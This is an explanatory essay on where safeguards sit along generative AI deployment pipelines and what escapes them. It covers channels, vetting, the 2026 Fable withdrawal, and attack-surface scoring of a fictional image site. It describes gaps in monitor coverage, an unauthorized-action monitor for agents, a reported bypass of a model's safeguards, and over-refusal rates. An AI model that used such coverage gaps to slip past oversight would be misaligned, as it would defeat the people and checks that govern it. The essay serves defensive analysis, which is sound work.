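# Where safeguards sit in a generative AI deployment pipeline and what gets missed

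## The stages between a model and the person who sees its output

Generative AI products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, make text, images, audio or video in response to a request. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, distinguishes models from systems. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat interface, content filters and web access. These products are systems, so a request passes through several parts before anyone sees a result, and the result may then pass through other companies' products.

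The deployment pipeline is the chain of stages between a trained model and a person who receives its output, including hosting, interface, storage and sharing. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, blocks, limits, flags, labels or removes harmful use or output. Enforcement means applying a rule to a particular request, output, account or file, which is separate from writing the rule. A company may forbid fake photographs of real people in its terms of use but have no person or software checking for them at any stage of the pipeline.

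Whoever enforces a rule must be able to see the material and stop it. For every product, it therefore matters which stage enforces the rule and what material never passes through that stage.

### The eleven stages

The route from raw training data to a published picture, and sometimes to its removal, has eleven stages. The first two come before the deployment pipeline, but they determine what the model can produce.

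| Stage | What is visible there | Who controls it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Files in bulk; no user, no request | Developer, data suppliers | Prevent, by leaving material out |
| Training of the model | The model's behaviour on examples | Developer | Prevent, by teaching it to decline |
| Release decision | Test results | Developer | Prevent, by withholding or limiting access |
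| Hosting | Accounts and traffic | Whoever runs the computers | Block an account or a customer |
| System instructions | The product's purpose | Whoever builds the product | Prevent, reroute |
| Check on the request | Prompt and uploaded files | Product operator, sometimes the host | Block, reroute, flag |
| Generation | The model's internal activity | Host | Stop partway |
| Check on the output | The finished text or image | Product operator, sometimes the host | Block, flag, label |
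| Storage and account records | Past requests, outputs and account history | Whoever keeps the records | Flag patterns, suspend, report |
| Publication or sharing | File, caption, posting account | Platform | Label, limit, block |
| Removal after a report | The complaint and the item | Platform or hosting site | Remove, suspend |

### Before the user types anything

Suppose a ChatGPT user uploads a portrait of a town councillor and asks for an image of her in a restaurant, holding an envelope of banknotes, that looks like a snapshot taken from the next table. Most of the safeguards that would apply are described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a product's tests and protections. OpenAI's policies forbid sensitive fakes of real people.

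Long before this request, OpenAI filtered the training data to reduce personal information and keep out explicit material. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering limits harmful capabilities more effectively across broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It can do little to protect the councillor, because a model that has learned what hands, banknotes and restaurants look like from innocent photographs can combine them into an image of a bribe.

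Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts affect one another. The finished model is essentially a very large file of these numbers. Refusal training makes the model decline harmful requests, and a developer can also train it to respond with a harmless version of what was requested. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which covers the previous version, reports tests using prompts written to provoke violations. In the standard mode, 22.0 per cent of 3,112 images broke the rules. In "thinking" mode, which OpenAI trained to turn such prompts into safe pictures, 6.7 per cent of 6,944 images did.

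Later changes to the weights can undo this work. An adapter, often called a LoRA, is a small file of weight changes that makes a base model produce a particular subject, person or style. Anyone who has the model's weights can add one.

The release decision determines who holds the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of options, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through apps and APIs, to weights that anyone can download. An API (application programming interface) lets another company's software send requests to a model and receive the results while the weights stay on the host's computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's involvement, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The distribution channel, meaning the route by which people get the model, therefore determines which of the later stages exist. The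 councillor request goes through ChatGPT, so it has to reach a computer where OpenAI runs its checks.

The host of that computer can see which account is making a request and can block that account. The volume of images limits what else the host can do, so software has to do nearly all the judging. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the announcement of the next version, people create 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API.

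The request is then combined with the system instructions, standing text that the product's operator places ahead of the user's words. These instructions state what the product is for and which requests the model should decline, and they work only as far as the model follows them. OpenAI writes them for ChatGPT, while a company that builds a portrait app on the API writes its own. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* (child sexual abuse material) states that such developers are responsible for their users' compliance with the law.

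### From request to picture

Next comes a classifier, a separate model or component that checks whether a request, an output or the main model's internal activity breaks a rule. OpenAI offers developers a free one. It takes text and images and returns an overall yes or no, plus a yes or no and a score for each of 13 categories, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). It checks only text for hate, harassment and illicit advice, so a developer who relied on it would get no verdict in the hate category on a hateful picture.

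Images 2.5 has its own two-step check. Software built on a language model screens each request before it reaches the image generator and refuses it if it breaks policy. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then examines all the text and images going into the generator. OpenAI also analyses the prompt and upload together. The councillor request requires this because the prompt describes an unnamed woman with an envelope, the upload is an ordinary portrait, and only combining them produces a fake. Even this analysis cannot determine whether the user is planning a smear or a poster for an amateur play in which the councillor has agreed to act.

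OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes another kind of check, which screens uploads for CSAM. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so it can find only images that have already been catalogued. OpenAI also uses a classifier to detect uncatalogued images.

The host can monitor the model during generation. For its text model GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that track the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. The Images 2.5 checks run before and after generation.

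After the image is generated, the safety reasoning model checks it and can block it before the user sees it. The face, banknotes and restaurant now appear together in one image, so this check depends much less on how the user worded the request.

OpenAI also adds two provenance labels, marks that indicate how a piece of media was made. One is metadata (data that describes a file) in an industry format called C2PA, and the other is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. They help people who encounter the picture later recognise it as AI-made, but don't stop anyone from seeing it. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can forge or remove both kinds of mark.

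### How often the checks go wrong

A check's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

A check's miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much harmful material reaches the check. In the Images 2.0 tests, OpenAI's automated grader judged 685 standard-mode images to break policy. The check on images missed 12.7 per cent of these, the check on prompts missed 22.8 per cent, and 3.9 per cent got past both. In thinking mode, 12.5 per cent got past both. But the share of all images that were harmful and undetected was just under 1 per cent in either mode, because thinking mode produced fewer images that broke policy.

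OpenAI reports that an unsafe image got through on 1.09 per cent of test prompts for Sunburst, one of the two models behind Images 2.5. OpenAI designed the prompts in both sets of tests to provoke violations, so the figures are not estimates of how often violations occur in ordinary use.

Lowering the miss rate tends to raise the false alarm rate. OpenAI (2025) tested its earlier 4o image generator on thousands of hostile conversations from outside testers. When the system relied only on blocking prompts and outputs, it produced rule-breaking output in 4.5 per cent of cases and wrongly refused 5.9 per cent of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, the first figure fell to 2.9 per cent and the second rose to 14.4 per cent. These rates also come from hostile test material rather than everyday use, but at 4 billion images a week, even a 1 per cent false alarm rate in everyday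 use would mean roughly 40 million wrongly blocked images.

Companies that buy detection tools often don't know how accurate the tools are. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, an engineer choosing a CSAM detector typically cannot find out how it performs, including how often it misses AI-generated material.

### After the picture reaches the user

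If the councillor's picture gets through, the operator can still spot a pattern that a check on one request would miss, such as an account that has asked for pictures of five councillors in a week. It can do this only if it keeps records of past requests. OpenAI runs automated searches for unsafe patterns across conversations with GPT-5.6. For suspected biological misuse of its image models, it adds human reviewers, and it suspends some accounts. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, the video-generation company Runway threatens a permanent ban for sexual content involving children and, where appropriate, a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

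The user then downloads the picture and posts it on a social network, where OpenAI can no longer block it. The network has the file, the caption and the posting account, but not the prompt or the original portrait. It must therefore judge a plausible photograph of a woman with an envelope, perhaps with the help of a label that is still attached.

Some developers run the sharing stage themselves, which gives them more material to check. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI ran classifiers on comments, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions as well as on prompts and video frames. Each of these is a surface, a point where data enters or leaves the system.

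Removal starts when somebody complains. The councillor reports the post, and the network can take it down and suspend the account. OpenAI has internal tools that help it assess whether one of its products made a given image. None of this removes the copies that other people have saved. The same problem applies to models. Bengio and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face, where users upload and download models, can hinder casual misusers by deleting a model, but a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere.

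### Development, deployment and the wider ecosystem

Bengio and colleagues sort technical safeguards into three groups. The first makes the model itself safer during development, and includes data filtering and refusal training. The second monitors and controls the system in deployment, using input and output filters, monitors of user behaviour and of the model's internal activity, and human oversight. The third helps people track AI models and their output across the wider ecosystem, using watermarks, metadata, detectors of AI-generated content and methods for tracing which models derive from which.

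Of the eleven stages, the first group covers training data and training, the second runs roughly from hosting to account records, and the third matters most after publication. The release decision and removal after a report do not fit neatly into any group, because both are organisational decisions more than technical measures.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) instead divides the process by what happens to the information, which can be in seven states: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. This list draws attention to material that no user typed. For instance, the thinking mode of Images 2.0 can draw on live web searches, and a check that read only the user's words would not cover the search results.

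Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate. One crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

OpenAI's test figures also leave out coverage, the share of harmful traffic that reaches a given check. They would not include someone who made the councillor's picture with an open-weight model on a home computer.

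## How the distribution channel decides who can enforce

The distribution channel decides which companies handle a request and how each can intervene. Someone who makes the councillor's picture on a home computer may use the same prompt as the ChatGPT user and get nearly the same image, but the request never goes through OpenAI's checks.

To enforce a rule at any stage, a company or person must see the material (such as a prompt, uploaded file, image or account), have both the right and the technical means to refuse or remove it, and reach it while they can still change the outcome. A cloud company that has promised not to read its customers' traffic could stop a harmful request but never sees it. A reporter who finds the councillor's picture on a social network cannot take it down. The network can, but if 10,000 people have already saved copies, removing the picture achieves much less than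 blocking it before publication would have.

Few companies meet all three conditions along the whole pipeline. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes AI supply chains in which each participant can generally see and control only the components it manages. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), knowledge is also divided among participants. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them. The companies that adapt a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know their own plans but may not know how the model tends to fail.

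The law assigns duties by role, whether or not the company in that role is able to carry them out. Under the EU's AI Act, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies it to 1,901 AI incidents, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses one under its authority. A company can hold either role and still be unable to see the stage where things go wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software suppliers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users, and that this shift can undermine risk management when the people responsible lack practical control.

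### Six channels compared

The table shows who can meet the three conditions in each channel. It groups the eleven stages into five, and the third column includes system instructions.

| Channel | Data, training and release | Hosting | Instructions and checks on request, generation and output | Account records | Publication and removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, for each user | Developer inside the app; other platforms elsewhere |
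| API in another company's product | Developer | Developer, for each business customer | Developer and customer | Customer, for each user; developer only if the customer sends identifiers | Customer inside its product; other platforms elsewhere |
| Third-party cloud | Developer | Cloud company or developer, depending on who runs the service | The same company, plus the customer | Whoever the contract allows to review traffic, plus the customer | Customer inside its product; other platforms elsewhere |
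| Model built into a social platform | Platform, or its supplier | Platform | Platform | Platform | Platform, for posts on its own site |
| Model on the user's device | Developer | User | Only software on the device | User, unless the software reports back | Other platforms |
| Open weights | Developer | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Other platforms; hosting sites for their copies of the model |

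In its own app, a developer can act at every stage until the user posts the picture elsewhere.

A social platform with a built-in model can enforce at more points. *Whose Risks Count?* treats a platform's own AI as deployed by the platform when it answers in public. If the councillor's picture came from such a model, the same company could refuse the request, block the image, remove the post and suspend the account. The case of Grok on X illustrates that a company with these options may not use them.

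A software supplier has far fewer ways to enforce safeguards when the model runs on the user's device. It can install a classifier alongside the model and improve it through updates, but it receives no prompts and so can't look for patterns across requests. Models that run locally can now do serious work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, described using Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop to interpret model weights. In practice, a model locked inside an app differs from one with open weights in how easily the user can remove the accompanying checks, and a user with full control of the computer has a good chance of removing them in either case.

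### The customer between the developer and the user

Suppose a company builds a portrait app on OpenAI's API and signs up 40,000 people. The company's software sends all their requests to OpenAI with the company's own key. OpenAI sees the prompts and images, but they all come from one account, so only the app company knows which person typed each prompt.

OpenAI largely leaves checks on an app's users to the company that runs the app. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises customers to make users register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. These are recommendations, so one company may have its users' legal names while another has no information about them.

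This makes proportionate enforcement difficult. For GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. One user asking for help with a dangerous pathogen could therefore cause the other 39,999 to lose access to their app.

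End-user identifiers are meant to prevent this. The app company attaches a string of characters to each request, using the same string each time for the same person. OpenAI recommends creating the string by hashing a username or email address, which produces a code that doesn't reveal the original. OpenAI can then tell that two requests came from the same person without knowing who it is. If the portrait app sends a million requests a week and one user is behind 50 dangerous ones, those 50 are 0.005 per cent of the account's traffic, but they might be nearly all the requests under that user's identifier.

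When a request looks suspicious, OpenAI can hold back its response to that user while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it can block that user's identifier from its models altogether. It currently takes these steps for suspicious biological or chemical activity, so someone making fake photographs would not necessarily face them.

Identifiers are only a partial fix, because app companies don't have to send them. They also don't carry over from one OpenAI interface to another, so a company that uses separate interfaces for text and images must send the same string to both. A blocked person who opens a new account with the app may get a new identifier, and OpenAI relies on the app company to prevent that. OpenAI can also block the wrong person, and it says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

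Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar arrangement. Its *API Safeguards Tools* lets customers decide whether to pass on hashed user IDs, and suggests that they warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break Anthropic's rules.

Some apps reach models through another company, such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to models made by many developers. When a developer requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a new hash that incorporates the identifier the app supplied. If the app supplies none, all its users share one identity, and a block that one user triggers can affect the whole account. An app company can also mark a user as inactive in OpenRouter's register, but this doesn't stop that user's requests.

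### One monitor, different results

The distribution channel can change what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, even when the developer runs the same model and monitor everywhere. OpenAI's Astra models can work as agents, carrying out long tasks such as changing files or moving data without someone approving each step. OpenAI checks their reasoning and actions with a misalignment monitor, a set of classifiers that look for actions the user may not have authorised.

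OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) explains that when the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing. In the API, the task stops. OpenAI controls the screen in ChatGPT, so it can ask the person who set the task. Through the API, it connects only to the customer's software, and there may be nobody watching. The software receives an error, and the customer has to find the right person to review what the agent did.

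OpenAI's own apps do not all offer the review either. On mobile, or when the customer has a zero data retention agreement, OpenAI may end a chat without a detailed explanation or any way to resume it, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*

Coverage also varies within the API. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that covers the Responses interface but not Chat Completions, which still has other safety checks. In Responses, the monitor can block further steps only if the customer uses one of three features that let OpenAI recognise a request as the continuation of an earlier conversation. Without one of these features, the customer can still receive alerts, but OpenAI does not stop the conversation automatically. A programmer may have chosen between the two interfaces for convenience, without thinking of it as a safety decision.

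The monitor also runs alongside the task instead of holding each action for review, so an agent may already have deleted a folder by the time the monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI therefore tells customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. A customer who requires approval can block a deletion before it happens, which OpenAI cannot always do.

### Who looks at traffic in someone else's cloud

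Large companies often reach models through a cloud provider they already use. The model's developer may then see everything or nothing, depending on the contract and who runs the service.

Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, changed who may review some customers' prompts and outputs within a few months. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Bedrock customers who wanted these models had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people might review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported strong objections from customers who had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed inside AWS. AWS now treats that data-sharing setting as outdated. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that AWS stores the traffic for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 itself, may have its own staff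 review what classifiers flag, and does not share the stored material with Anthropic.

On Microsoft's cloud, by contrast, Anthropic runs the service for the same family of models, even on Microsoft's computers, and reviews the content its safety systems flag, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. For models that Microsoft runs itself, Microsoft does not share prompts and outputs with the developer, and its own filter screens them if the customer has filtering switched on.

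For a single plainly harmful request, these differences may matter little. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company's usage policy and real-time classifiers apply to all traffic for its most capable models, on every platform. The differences matter more for misuse spread over many requests. If someone sends half of the requests through Bedrock and half through Anthropic's own API, neither company's stored prompts would contain the whole pattern.

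### Access by vetting

A request to find a weakness in server software looks much the same whether it comes from the server's owner or an attacker, so a classifier must either frustrate owners by blocking it or help attackers by allowing it. Developers have therefore begun to decide whether to allow cybersecurity requests based partly on who is asking.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers that Anthropic deliberately set to block some probably harmless requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic kept this division in the 5.2 versions, which it added to its list of restricted and specially monitored models on 9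 November.

Many security workers had been meeting high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers for people and organisations that the company has approved. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for work such as analysing malware and checking fixes. Daybreak Red is for more advanced authorised testing and also gives access to specialised cyber models. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval.

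GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer requests under the Blue tier, but GPT-6.2 Astra relaxes its standard safeguards only under the Red tier. Even approved users get the standard safeguards on the newer models until they turn Daybreak on for a request.

OpenAI requires individuals to pass an identity check, have a paid plan and use a physical security key. The key is a small device they must have to sign in, so a stolen password is much less useful. Individuals can apply only for Blue, since Red is for organisations.

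OpenAI also forbids approved organisations from extending Daybreak to their customers or to outside users. Otherwise, OpenAI could approve one company and then serve thousands of people it hasn't vetted through that company's use of the API. Firms that want to build OpenAI's cyber models into products for sale go through a separate partner programme, in which OpenAI helps them build and test the product, including its safeguards.

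Vetting gives a developer evidence about who is making a request that no prompt can supply. It is less effective against a dishonest employee of an approved organisation, which is one reason to keep other safeguards in place after approval. It also requires a host that can refuse access.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

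Anthropic could block any account, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Because the order depended on nationality, Anthropic blocked everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need ways to check users' nationality.

The withdrawal also had to go through other companies. Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all Bedrock users, as InfoQ reported.

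The dispute began with a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complied with the order but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow finding. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the ability that had worried the government was still available in other models after the recall.

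Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government cleared Mythos 5 for what it called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable on its own products the next day, with the cloud platforms to follow. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that access was again global.

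The model returned with a new classifier, which according to Anthropic blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also caused more false alarms in ordinary coding. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could switch it off after release and change the safeguards for every user at once, without asking users to install anything.

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the order could have stopped the company from distributing more copies, but it would not have affected the copies people had downloaded in the first three days. A new classifier would have protected only those who chose to add it.

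### What remains when the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights is a choice about enforcement as well as access. The developer gives up control over every later stage of the pipeline, which leaves four means of control.

When a developer releases a model's weights, the effects of data filtering and refusal training are included in them. The effects of filtering tend to last longer, because a user who removes the refusals still has a model that was never trained on the filtered data.

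Testing before release is the developer's last chance to find a problem while it can still withhold the model. The developer needs to test the model both as it stands and with its refusals removed, because some of the people who download it will remove them.

The licence can forbid particular uses and gives the developer a legal claim against anyone who breaks it. To use that claim, the developer has to learn of the breach and find the person responsible, which may work against a company that openly sells a portrait app but is of little use against an anonymous user with a home computer.

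Errors made at these early stages are hard to correct later, even in hosted systems. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) divide the life of a language model into 32 stages and place the most consequential and least reversible security decisions in the group that covers training, testing and packaging. They argue that controls added at deployment can seldom, by themselves, repair a fault from that group. They base their framework on earlier literature and standards, and support this view with reasoning, not measurements.

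Batzolis and colleagues find that three major governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, concentrate their requirements for documents, logs and reports near deployment. With open weights, the developer may have nothing to log at that stage, and any record would exist only on the user's computer.

A cloud host can enforce rules on an open-weight model that runs on its service. When a company runs OpenAI's gpt-oss models through Bedrock, AWS can see the account and refuse requests, as it can with any other model it hosts. However, AWS stores flagged traffic from OpenAI's other models but exempts gpt-oss. Customers who dislike a host's rules can also run the same weights elsewhere.

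The arguments for and against openness rest on much the same facts. With no host in the middle, a hospital can process patient records without sending them to another company, something several Bedrock customers worried about in June. A business in Europe or Asia does not lose its model overnight because Washington has issued an order. Researchers can examine and change the weights themselves, and can publish what they find, including faults the developer missed, without the developer's permission.

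Open weights can also help defenders when hosted models refuse their requests. Constellation Research reported that when AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the site defended itself with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Vetted access helps some of these defenders, but only those a developer has approved, and a company under attack may not have time to wait for approval.

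Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of control depends on what the model adds to what people can already download. If similar models are already public, withholding another does little to protect people and denies many of them its benefits. If the model would give attackers something new, the developer must recognize that before release, because it cannot take the weights back afterward.

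## Listing every way in and out of a system

A company that hosts a model can refuse any request it sees, but its checks cover only the material someone thought to send through them. Attack-surface analysis is a software security method for finding the rest. An analyst lists every point where data enters or leaves a system, estimates what an attacker could do with each, and decides which to remove or guard.

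### Counting opportunities instead of bugs

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), Howard, Pincus and Wing looked for a way to tell whether one version of Windows was more secure than another. People usually counted known bugs, but that method misses undiscovered bugs and gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one.

Howard and colleagues counted features that attackers tend to use, whether or not those features had known flaws. Their list for Windows had 20 kinds of feature, including open network connections, guest accounts and folders that anyone could change. Each instance added a weight to the total. A service (a program running in the background) added 0.4, plus 0.8 if it started by default and 0.9 if it ran with administrator privileges.

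Windows NT 4.0 with its web server scored 598.3 as installed and 395.4 after the researchers applied a security checklist. Windows 2000 went from 342.2 to 305.1. The lower scores matched what users had seen, since the Code Red worm did not affect machines set up according to the checklists. Windows 2000 came with its web server switched on, and many people whose computers caught Code Red or a similar worm, including one of the three researchers, did not know they were running a web server.

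In one example, the Windows browser and email program used the same component to display web pages, so an attacker could reach a fault in that component through either a website or an email.

Howard and colleagues warned against reading much into the totals. Adding the number of network connections to the number of user accounts mixes different units, and two systems with opposite weaknesses can get the same score. They thought the separate counts were more useful, but only for comparing versions of the same system.

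### The formal version

The Windows list depended on experts who knew how attackers had used Windows before. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, replaced it with definitions that people could apply to other software. They define a system's attack surface as three sets, written ⟨M, C, I⟩:

- M contains the entry and exit points, which are the pieces of code, or methods, that receive data from outside or send data out.
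- C contains the channels, such as network connections, through which outsiders reach that code.
- I contains the untrusted data items: files, cookies, database records and other stored data that the system and an outsider share.

Each item gets a ratio of damage potential to effort. Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do with the item, and effort is the work of getting the access rights needed to use it. Adding up the ratios in each set gives three numbers:

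⟨ sum of ratios in M, sum of ratios in C, sum of ratios in I ⟩

The researchers measured two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, and two file servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. They scored each method by dividing its damage value by its effort value. In Courier, 56 methods ran with full control of the computer (damage value 5) and were open to anyone who connected (effort value 1), so each scored 5. Another 31 had full control but required a login (effort value 3), so each scored 1.67. The remaining 142 ran with an ordinary user's powers (damage value 3) and required a login, so each scored 1.

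| Server | Methods | Channels | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 522.00 (recalculated: 473.67) | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD | 312.99 (recalculated: 322.00) | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

Two of the published totals for methods do not match the paper's own counts and weights. The figures in brackets are recalculated from those counts and weights, and they do not change the rankings. Cyrus has the smaller attack surface for methods and stored data, and Courier has the smaller one for channels, so an administrator still has to decide which of these matters more.

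Manadhata and colleagues tested whether these were the right three sets by going through 110 Microsoft security bulletins, which gave them 202 observations of vulnerabilities. All 202 involved a method, 170 involved a channel and 108 involved stored data. They also surveyed 20 experienced system administrators. Seventeen agreed that data belonged in the definition, and none disagreed.

### Data that the system reads later

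Untrusted data items are the easiest part of the attack surface to overlook. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) defines them as data that stays visible to both the user and the system across runs of the program. For example, an attacker can write something to a file that the system may read a week later.

A prompt normally arrives through one entry point and the software uses it at once, so a check placed there will see it. But a picture's title goes into a database through another form, and other code fetches it later to show on a page, answer a search or build a new request. By then the software may treat it as the site's own data. Tags, usernames, the names of uploaded files and the text fields inside those files work the same way. An uploaded adapter is also stored data, although it consists of weights instead of words, and the system reads it each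 time someone picks it to make a picture.

Auxiliary surfaces are the ways into and out of a system other than the main prompt and the main output. Making a prompt check more accurate would not help it catch content that passes through these surfaces, because that content never goes through the prompt box.

### Twelve surfaces of an invented site

Marlow is a fictional image-generation site. Anyone with a free account can type a prompt, upload a reference picture and publish the result in a public gallery with a title and tags. Other users can comment on it or press "more like this", which makes Marlow write a new request from the picture's title and tags. Users with paid accounts can upload adapters and save prompts for other people to use. Marlow deletes each reference picture after use but copies its file name and caption to the finished picture's page.

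The site has four checks. The prompt check scans what a user types into the prompt box, the upload check scans the reference picture, the output check scans the finished picture, and a text filter scans titles and comments.

In the table, damage runs from 1 to 5, depending on how serious the harm could be and how many people it could reach. Effort is 1 if a free account is enough and 2 if a user needs a paid one. As in the formal method, effort measures the access a user needs, not the skill.

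| Surface | Set | Damage | Effort | Ratio | Prompt check | Upload check | Output check | Text filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt box | M | 3 | 1 | 3 | Reads | | | |
| Reference picture | M | 4 | 1 | 4 | | Reads | | |
| Finished picture | M | 4 | 1 | 4 | | | Reads | |
| Title | I | 3 | 1 | 3 | | | | Reads |
| Comment | I | 2 | 1 | 2 | | | | Reads |
| Tags | I | 3 | 1 | 3 | | | | |
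| Username | I | 2 | 1 | 2 | | | | |
| Name of uploaded file | I | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| Caption inside uploaded file | I | 2 | 1 | 2 | | | | |
| Saved prompt | I | 4 | 2 | 2 | | | | |
| Adapter weights | I | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | | | | |
| Adapter name and description | I | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | | | | |

Marlow has two channels, a website open to free accounts and an API for paid ones. If each has a damage value of 1, the website scores 1 and the API scores 0.5, and the whole site scores ⟨11, 1.5, 19⟩. This calculation simplifies the formal method, which would also count the code behind each field.

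At least one check reads each of the three surfaces in M. The text filter reads two of the nine kinds of stored data, and no check reads the other seven. These gaps appear as rows of empty cells and account for 14 of the 19 points.

Suppose a user publishes a harmless picture of a woman in a restaurant and tags it with the town councillor's name and an accusation of bribery. The picture passes the output check, and no check covers the tags. If another user then presses "more like this", the software copies the name and the accusation into a new request. The prompt check covers only the prompt box, which is empty, so only the output check can still stop the new picture.

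Marlow could close part of the gap by moving the prompt check directly in front of the image generator, like the safety reasoning model described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* system card. The check would then cover saved prompts and any tags the software used in a request. It would still miss tags that only appear on a page. To catch those, Marlow could extend its text filter to every field that people can see, much as OpenAI ran classifiers on comments in Sora 2.

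With both changes, only the row for adapters would still be empty. A text filter can't check an adapter's weights because they contain no text, and the output check can examine only the images the adapter produces, one at a time.

### What the scores can and cannot tell

Another analyst could reasonably score Marlow differently. If a paid account costs very little, they might set its effort at 1, which would raise the score for adapter weights from 2.5 to 5 and move them from sixth place to first.

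The choice of weights can also change the ranking of real software. When Manadhata and colleagues varied the weights for two file servers, one choice gave Wu-FTPD the larger attack surface for methods, by 444.6 to 349.7, and another put ProFTPD ahead, by 1,785.3 to 1,672.1. The ranking of the mail servers rarely changed, because Courier had far more entry and exit points.

In *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*, Heumann, Keller and Türpe designed a scoring system for websites, which are closer to Marlow. They weighted a file upload at 8 and an ordinary form at 1, based on their own estimate of relative importance. The scale mostly records whether a feature is present, so a research group's mostly static website scored 16.83, almost the same as two document-management systems at 16.98. They call the single score "a lossy compression" and recommend comparing the separate parts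 when the details matter.

The empty cells in Marlow's table don't depend on any of these choices. An engineer can find out whether a check reads the tags by following a tag from the form to the page. The right-hand side of the table is therefore more reliable than the scores for deciding where to put safeguards.

The totals also don't measure the probability of attack. A standard risk calculation multiplies the chance of each event by its consequences. Manadhata and Wing found the chances too hard to estimate, so they set them all to 1, as if every item had a fault that somebody could exploit. They point out that a system with 1,000 entry points that each score 1 therefore has a larger total than a system with one entry point that scores 999, although most people would consider the first one safer. They did not expect such extremes when comparing similar systems. On a site like Marlow, however,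 one popular adapter might produce more harmful pictures than all the usernames combined.

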